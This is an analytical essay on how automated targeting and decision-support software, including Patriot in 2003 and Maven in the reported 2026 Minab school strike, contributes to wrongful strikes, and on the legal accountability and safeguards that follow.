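On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

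Patriot's software classifies objects by features such as their speed and flight path. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the criteria for this label were too broad, so a descending Tornado could meet them. The criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the threats expected from Iraq.

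The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If the label had been right, they could have lost their radar and their lives by waiting. They checked whether the aircraft would identify itself as friendly but received no reply, which made the wrong label look more credible. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture.

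The board considered the crew fully trained, but found that the training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal, but over Iraq there were thousands of friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

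In the F/A-18 case, the crew may not have intended to fire. In *Army of None*, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre recounts that the system displayed a ballistic missile and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the decisive human action was readying the launchers.

### A school on part of an old base

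On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab while children were waiting for their parents to collect them. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

According to The New York Times (2026), satellite images show that a fence went up between the building and the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* uses the images to date the dividing wall to 2015 and reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Officials briefed on the inquiry did not know exactly when the school had opened.

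Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Because there were real military targets beside the school, an old record that placed another one there would not have looked strange.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US database of potential targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for updating it. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's data still labelled the school building as a military target, and that Central Command officers used this data to create the coordinates for the strike. A source told The Washington Post that the building was an approved target identified as a factory. Another source knew of an arms depot target in the same area.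 These accounts differ on what the staff thought the building was, but none suggests that they knew it was a school.

The damage also suggests that the missile did not simply miss the base. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) identifies at least eight impact sites in the compound, including the school. The Business Standard's visual investigation, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres. Strikes on separate buildings would produce this pattern.

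In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that US forces had hit the school by accident while attacking the base. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) summarises the mission as concluding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. This is compatible with the reported database error, because the military could have aimed at the building after mistaking it for something else. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

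### The correction that never reached the target file

A US official told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*) that a US government analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The people developing targets never learned of it.

Bloomberg later reported how this happened, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the analyst spotted the changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports that a note identifying the site as a school was missed, and that a move between MIDB and MARS, two databases overseen by the DIA, was delayed.

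Several other checks should have caught the outdated record. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Central Command officers are also responsible for checking the data they receive. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times in March that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data.

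The military also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The cuts to that office under Hegseth stopped its work on the list. Bloomberg's sources said that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official had reviewed the Minab site.

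Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a legal review based on the old DIA classification would not have exposed the mistake. If the lawyer saw only the same file, approval would have added little, as with the shared-source reviews calculated earlier.

A separate source was easy to find. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. About 1,000 targets were struck on the first day. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each target record with recent imagery and a public map, checking them all would take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour day for 17 analysts.

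That estimate benefits from hindsight, because it is easier to recognise a school in an image after learning that it is one. Analysts were also dealing with hundreds of locations added to the target set in the weeks before the war. Many changes of use, such as a clinic moving into a former office, would not be visible from above, but the changes at Minab were. The building was also a fixed target, so the time pressure came from the schedule of the attack.

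According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran, for reasons of "expediency". Officials told CNN that this decision led directly to the strike on the school. The published descriptions of the warnings concern potential targets in general and do not show that anyone warned the commanders about this building. Even a general warning would have given them a reason to recheck old records before using them, so the exact wording and the list of recipients matter, but neither is public.

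### Counting the dead

The reported death toll varies by source and date. Early counts were uncertain partly because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. In the spring, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official count from 168 to 156 after further investigation. Airwars (2026) built its own list from dozens of sources and updated it in October.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Children |
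|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media in March, as reported by The Washington Post | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Earlier Iranian toll, as reported by Airwars | 168 | Not separated |
| Minab prosecutor in April, as reported by Airwars | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars' own list in October | At least 157, all named | 123 |

The other victims in the prosecutor's count were 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from the clinic next door. Another passage in the Airwars record gives a minimum of 152 deaths, excluding people whose deaths the researchers could not confirm independently. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The better-documented counts are therefore close, although Iranian officials were still giving a figure above 175 in July.

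Sources also disagree about how many missiles hit the school itself. Bloomberg reports that two hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes on the compound in quick succession. Survivors told Iranian media that a second missile followed within about a minute. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

### An unpublished inquiry

By 11 March, the military's preliminary investigation had already found that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated data had probably led to the mistake. A general from outside Central Command then took over an independent investigation and submitted findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that further delay followed because mistakes that had accumulated over several years needed more examination.

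CNN also reported that, as of early July, commanders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review. Analysts had completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike. The third stage, the full review, would have used all available intelligence to explain what had happened. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Others considered its absence unprecedented after such a prominent strike. They also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used them.

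Public statements lagged behind the findings. President Trump blamed Iran in March and said on 24 June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. When senators demanded the findings in July, the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month.

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was not known to have been released by early December.

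### Where AI may have entered

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. The officials said that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. A former senior defence official cautioned in The Washington Post against blaming Maven, because the United States had spent decades preparing targets for a possible war with Iran. The official would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

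AI has a larger role in the later reports. Bloomberg's sources in the review said that overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts had all contributed to the strike. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

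The Pentagon has published no official finding that AI was to blame, although Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blamed it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident was still under investigation. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

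The March and September accounts may both be right, because they address different parts of the failure. The building was no longer part of the base by 2016, and Project Maven began in 2017. If the military label dates from the building's years on the base, as Just Security describes, Maven did not create it. Maven could still have copied the label into a recommendation, ranked the target highly, or led staff to believe that the data had passed a check. Just Security says this could have "laundered" an old mistake, depending on how Maven used the DIA's data.

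If staff at Central Command checked less because they expected Maven to flag bad data, they made the kind of omission error that CSET had warned about. But whether they were overconfident depends on what they had been told about Maven in their training and procedures, and by their superiors and Palantir.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that Palantir saw a use for such a check, but not that the earlier version was defective, since nobody has published the military's requirements for it.

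The pace of the campaign makes AI's contribution harder to isolate. Maven helped staff prepare targets quickly, but commanders chose to strike more than 1,000 in a day, and the Pentagon chose to cut the staff who might have questioned them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an article about the whole campaign, reported former officials' view that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed while people may have been unable to keep up. That view is consistent with the software having passed on a false record, since it would still have been working as programmed.

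In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision at Minab. That is likely, since US procedures require human approval, but what the software contributed is still unclear. Maven's records for this target, which the Pentagon has not released, should show whether the system proposed the site or only displayed an existing entry, whether the screen gave the date of the intelligence, and how long anyone spent reviewing it. The approving officer's name and reasons are also unpublished.

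### Why one rule about trust would fail

The Vincennes crew needed to give more weight to correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, while the Patriot crew needed to doubt a wrong label. An instruction to trust the system more might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Tornado, and an instruction to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. At Minab, if the reports are right, the staff could have distrusted Maven completely, checked the DIA record themselves, and still approved the strike, so they needed a source that did not depend on that record.

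In all three cases, people may have inferred too much from the lack of a response or alert. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, the Tornado did not return a signal identifying it as friendly, and Maven reportedly raised no alert about the school. Each had an innocent or technical explanation. Before relying on the absence of an alert, an officer needs to know whether the system would have produced one if something were wrong.

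Old records caused wrongful strikes long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. A failure like the one at Minab can therefore occur without AI. Even so, the one at Minab might not have happened without Maven, which may have helped staff process more targets than they could properly check.

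These investigations cannot show how often such errors occur, because inquiries begin only after a visible disaster. They leave out cases in which a crew caught a wrong label or nobody noticed the damage it caused. If the old record at Minab had described an empty warehouse as a barracks, the strike might have been counted as a success.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they are also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. A pilot may care more about the risk per flight, while a Patriot operator deciding whether to believe a label needs to know how often such labels are right.

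A random audit would be the more informative way to estimate the error rate for the 13,000 targets struck in Iran. Dividing one school by 13,000 would give a misleadingly low rate, because it counts only the best-known mistake. Suppose investigators checked 500 randomly chosen targets against independent evidence and found that ten had been wrongly classified. The estimated error rate would be 2 per cent, or about 260 of the 13,000, with a plausible range of roughly 125 to 475.

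The same audit could test proposed remedies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a person. Investigators could run this check and Palantir's new functions on the audited records as they stood before the strikes, and count how many false entries each method caught and how many valid targets it also flagged.

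## Who answers for a recommended strike

The law of war places its duties on states and people. Software can change what an officer knows and can reasonably believe about a target, but the duties remain with those states and people. An audit could find false entries in a target database, but it would not determine who must answer for a strike that relied on one of those entries.

### What an attacker has to do

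Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security calls that last phrase critical because it requires an up-to-date assessment of the object. When in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. A program can give a building a target value of 9 out of 10 because of an old label when the building is now a clinic, so a high value does not establish that the building is a military objective.

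Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate deaths and score a target's importance, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so a person has to make the judgement. If the file wrongly describes the target as an empty depot, the program may predict no civilian deaths, and almost any strike will look proportionate.

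Under Article 57, which sets out the precautions required in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. This duty covers the choice of both unit and target, so an error in a unit's stock record can matter even when the target is lawful. What is feasible depends on time and resources, so an attacker can do less checking on a launcher about to move than on a building that has stood for decades.

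The United States has not joined the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has applied the rules to decision support. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* argues that people must make the legal determinations and that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough. It adds that commanders must consider all the information available to them. An officer who ignored a program's warning about civilians would therefore be in a weak position too.

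### The state, the commander and the individual

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and nobody has to prove that a particular officer meant to hit a civilian building. But governments disagree about honest mistakes. According to Just Security, the law of war requires that the target actually be a military objective, while the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it was one. Under the American view, much depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the software. A commander who has seen test results for similar targets has better grounds for trust than one who has only heard that the system checks its data.

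A commander answers for the decision to approve a strike and can also be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute sets the test for this second kind of liability. Just Security describes the test as knowing of a crime or consciously disregarding clear information about it, but the disregard wording applies to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime, which limits the difference between them. If the analysts and the fires officer made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to overlook. Software is not a subordinate under Article 28, so its wrong recommendation cannot serve as the required crime.

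Under the Rome Statute, an individual is guilty of the war crime of attacking civilian objects only if the attack was intentional. Prosecutors must normally prove both intent and knowledge, so negligence is not enough. US military law also has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it.

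Under Article 92, the wording of procedures matters. If a unit's rules tell the fires officer to check the date of the latest imagery, an officer who skips that check has neglected a clear duty. If they only tell the officer to "review the recommendation", a prosecutor would struggle to say what the officer failed to do.

### One recommendation and five people

Suppose software recommends that an aircraft drop a large bomb on a building it identifies as a rocket store at the edge of a town. The target is wrong because the building became a clinic four years ago, and the choice of unit is wrong because a nearby battery with much smaller rockets is available. The commander approves the strike, which kills patients in the clinic and a family next door.

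The intelligence agency that owns the target database could see that nobody had reviewed the entry for six years. One of its analysts noticed ambulances outside the building two years ago. This information would have stopped the strike, but the analyst recorded it in a separate system where the targeting staff would not look.

The developer had never heard of the building, but it knew that its program copied labels from the database without showing when anyone had last checked them. Both the developer and the military service that bought the program could have tested what officers do with out-of-date entries.

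The logistics officer knew that a convoy had reached the nearby battery at noon. The battery had not confirmed the delivery, so the shared record still showed that it had no rockets, and the software left the battery off the list. The logistics officer could not have known about the clinic but could have warned the fires staff that the stock figure was probably wrong. A strike with the smaller rockets might not have killed the family next door.

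The fires officer saw a label, a target value and a recommended aircraft. Nothing on the screen prompted the officer to ask when someone had last looked at the building or why the battery was missing from the list. Those questions would have exposed the old entry and the stock error.

The approving commander saw one line in a list of 40, with a note that a military lawyer had cleared the target. The lawyer had read the same file as everyone else. The commander could not have recognised a clinic from that line. But the commander had set how many targets to approve each hour and how many people would check them, and so could have known that each target was getting only a couple of minutes.

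The analyst suspected a clinic but did not know about the strike, and no one who did know shared that suspicion. A prosecutor who must prove both intent and knowledge in one person would probably fail, although the organisation as a whole had enough information to prevent the deaths. The duties in Article 57 clearly cover the commander and probably the fires officer. It is less clear whether they cover the logistics officer or the database owner, who neither planned the attack nor decided on it.

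### Is there an accountability gap?

Some argue that AI targeting advice creates an accountability gap, because software can contribute to a wrongful death for which no person meets the conditions for punishment, and the software itself cannot be punished. The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

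The reply correctly identifies who has the duty to decide, but having that duty does not make someone liable to punishment every time something goes wrong. A commander who reasonably relied on a false record may be blameless. The ICRC likewise says that individuals and their commanders are responsible, but accepts that the way these systems work may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility.

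Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is right but says it leaves a "legal loophole for accidents", because neither international nor domestic law guarantees victims a remedy. This loophole is older than AI, but decision support can widen it by spreading the relevant knowledge across more people and allowing more strikes. Some of those people are also hard to hold accountable. According to Just Security, Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it excludes civilian analysts and software engineers. Crootof adds that the government protects military contractors from product liability, so other people bear the cost of defects.

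An opposing objection is that the last person to approve a strike may take the blame for everyone else's failures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the clinic example, the fires officer would be easy to discipline. But punishing the officer would leave the old entry, the missing date and the hourly quota unchanged, and the next officer might well make the same mistake.

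This objection is a reason to look at who controlled each part of the failure, but it does not excuse an approver who had the time and means to check. The commander chose the pace, and someone senior accepted software that hid the date. Those decisions affected hundreds of recommendations, including the one the fires officer approved.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon make a specific person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates the target or recommends lethal force. This would stop people from shifting the blame to one another. But if that person cannot see how old the data is or refuse a target without penalty, the policy could deliberately create a crumple zone, in which someone takes the blame for errors they could not prevent. A fairer version would name several people in the target file: whoever last confirmed what the building was, whoever set the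 weights, whoever confirmed the ammunition figure, and whoever approved the strike.

Crootof also wants mechanisms to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war. If compensation did not depend on finding someone guilty, victims would not have to wait for a prosecution that might never happen. Paying compensation would give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents, though a weak one if the payments were small relative to a large defence budget.

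### The legal dispute over Minab

Several legal analyses of the school strike in Minab agree that it probably broke the law of war but disagree about whether it was a crime. According to Just Security, an attack on a civilian building violates distinction on its face, and the failure to verify the target is a separate violation. The building was a fixed site whose conversion was visible in ordinary satellite images, so the staff could feasibly have checked it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

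Just Security doubts that the strike was a war crime, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a working school, and considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff had at least consciously accepted the risk.

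Part of this disagreement is about the legal standard. The Rome Statute's test leaves little or no room for recklessness, but the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. The rest is about what the staff saw. Someone who opened a recent image, saw a playground and approved the strike anyway would fit Bo's description, but someone who saw only a military label may never have thought of the risk. The published accounts suggest the staff saw only the label, so Just Security's conclusion has better support so far.

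Later reporting makes that conclusion less certain. Just Security assumed that commanders had received no specific warning of the misclassification. CNN later reported that commanders had ignored general warnings about outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information before the attack. If 2 per cent of 1,000 targets were wrongly classified, as in the invented audit example, a commander who knew the rate would expect about 20 misclassified targets without knowing which ones. Laws that require intent to attack a particular civilian object deal poorly with that kind of knowledge, which becomes more common when software produces long target lists.

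A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation. The United Nations mission later found "reasonable grounds", which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

Whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles is a separate question. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and called parents, and that a second strike hit that room. If anyone monitoring the attack could see that the first missile had hit a school and could still have stopped the others, the duty of constant care required them to try. There may have been no time to do so if the missiles arrived within about a minute, as survivors said. The calls to parents suggest a longer interval, and the military's timing data should show how long it was.

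AI could change who was at fault. According to Bo, planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and such platforms have functions that flag old data. If so, failing to use those settings would itself breach the duty to take precautions. But Bo does not show that Maven had a function in February that could have flagged this record. If the function existed and staff had switched it off, they and their supervisors are mainly at fault. If it did not exist, investigators should ask why staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them.

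The United States also has a duty to investigate. According to Just Security, a credible allegation is enough to trigger that duty, and the Pentagon's own rules require the military to report and investigate possible violations. The general who led the inquiry came from outside Central Command, but lawmakers say the command has held on to the report since April, according to Egypt Independent. That gives the command whose decisions are in question control of the findings, which weakens the benefit of an outside investigator.

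### How far US policy reaches

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways' view that the directive leaves out decision support.

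That is the best reading for a program like Maven, but the boundary is awkward. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets by priority. The directive applies if a launcher's built-in computer does this, but probably not if a separate program on a fires officer's desk gives the same advice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

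Extending the directive to decision support would add some useful safeguards. The directive requires that weapons be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts, be tested again after changes, and use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. The services must also certify that operators have had suitable training. A rule about auditable data would have been relevant at Minab, although it would not by itself have made anyone check the record. However, Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes.

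The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive, but the directive does not require this. It sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, and it exempts some defensive systems from that review. Its standard of "appropriate" judgement is more flexible, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

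President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to warn against a rapid revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the current rule. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

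Under one clause of the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as placing accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the obligations in that clause concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The clause does not mention foreign civilians, although another part of the memorandum requires AI systems to comply with applicable law.

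The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military workflows around what AI can now do. The redesign could add better checks, such as a required second source for old target records, but it could also remove the people who do the checking now. This makes it more urgent to decide which checks a staff must keep.

Congress has begun to address recommendations directly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill. The bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the draft does not define, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reported on 26 October that Congress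 was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems. An earlier law, section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could improve testing, but it does not establish who answers for a strike.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that does not write laws, held a hearing on a subject close to the undefined phrase. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many situations the person approving a strike lacks enough information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Whether the approver has all three would be a better legal test than whether a human is present. A fires officer has some control if they can see the date of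 each source, have time to read it and can refuse without punishment, but very little if all they have is a yellow box and ten seconds to decide.

International commitments are broader but weaker. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision support, and calls for auditable data sources, well-defined uses, and training that reduces automation bias. But it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. States have negotiated about autonomous weapons for years, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) suggests that they consider whether AI decision support systems need a separate process. Such a process could focus on how advice shapes a human decision, but it could take years to produce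 anything.

Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use their products. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), and that ruling still stood in mid-November. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against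 its policies. Crootof argues that private companies are a poor safeguard because they usually gain by overstating what their products can do. Neither of Anthropic's disputed limits would have stopped Maven from recommending a target for a human to approve.

### Which safeguards address which errors

CSET recommends the first four safeguards in the table. Bo calls for better logs, as do Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The ICRC recommends cross-checking and enough time to deliberate.

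| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator qualification | An officer accepts a wrong pairing or misreads a score | Indirect, from experiments on other groups |
| Recurring unit certification | The software, staff or conditions change after approval | None published for AI-DSS |
| Responsible-AI officer | A known fault does not reach the people it affects | None published |
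| Incident records | Staffs repeat a mistake | Past records have revealed common causes |
| Logs of what the officer saw | Investigators cannot reconstruct the decision | Recorded data corrected the crew's account in the Vincennes case |
| Independent source check | The software and its reviewers rely on the same false record | Strong reasoning and the Minab case, but no field trial |
| Minimum review time | Staff approve targets without examining them | Army guidance, but no controlled test |

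CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination suited to their role. The Tomahawk experiment suggests that a test on reading the display is not enough, so the examination should also include many faulty recommendations. With only 20 planted errors, an officer who catches 14 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. A short test can identify people who miss nearly everything but cannot reliably rank the rest.

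Certification would apply the same idea to the whole unit, including its software and procedures. CSET suggests that units share performance data with testing experts and that commanders specify in advance when and where staff may use the system. Besides expiring each year, the certificate should lapse when the developer replaces a model or when the unit moves from open desert to a city.

**A responsible-AI officer** would collect reports of faults, warn other units and teach staff about the software's limits, much as safety officers do for accidents. At Minab, such an officer might have asked why the analyst's 2019 correction had not reached the target file, but only if the job covered the data as well as the model.

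The Pentagon's existing programme is understaffed and behind schedule. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. In February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions. By April, the department had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, or 55 per cent, against a target of 76 per cent for the previous fiscal year. It had no way to measure whether the completed tasks had made AI use more responsible. Adding an officer to every unit would achieve little if nobody at headquarters had the time or authority to act on the officers' reports.

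Incident records have the best historical support. The review that Crootof cites identified misidentification as a leading cause of civilian harm in Afghanistan, which gave the military a specific problem to work on. The same research found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so this does not prove that keeping records caused the improvement. It is still evidence against the assumption that protecting civilians must make missions less effective.

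Accurate records depend on people's willingness to report mistakes. Egypt Independent quotes a source who said that Hegseth and the White House became upset with the Defense Intelligence Agency's leadership after an analysis undermined President Trump's claims of effectiveness, and the agency's director later lost his job. An analyst who remembers that may hesitate to report a mistake in a politically important operation. CSET's comparison with accident reporting is useful because such systems work best when people can report an honest mistake without risking their careers.

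A log of the decision should preserve the software version, the review time, and the screen as it appeared, with the source and date of each fact. The log could protect an officer from unfair blame by proving that the screen showed no date, or expose an officer who dismissed a clear warning, though it would not prevent the first wrongful strike. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which links records so that later changes are easy to detect. This would make tampering harder, but it would not help if the system had never recorded the relevant facts.

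**Independent checks and time.** A check is independent if its information originates separately from the information it tests, even if the same person carries it out. Some targeting experts favour automatically comparing targets with public maps, which would qualify for a fixed building. A mismatch should not cancel the target by itself, because an enemy could mark a headquarters as a school on a public map. Of the seven safeguards, this one most directly addresses the reported failure at Minab.

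A minimum review time would make it harder for commanders to set a pace too fast for checking. The ICRC notes that US Army guidance recognises "tactical patience", or slowing down to assess a situation, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Extra time does not help if reviewers spend it rereading the same false record, so the rule should also require a specific check. Ten minutes per target, the figure used earlier for the first day in Iran, is practical for fixed targets. It may be impossible for a launcher that is firing at friendly troops and will move in five minutes, so commanders would need an exception. If the log recorded each use of the exception and the reason, a reviewer could see whether a staff was reserving it for emergencies or using it to keep up with the software.
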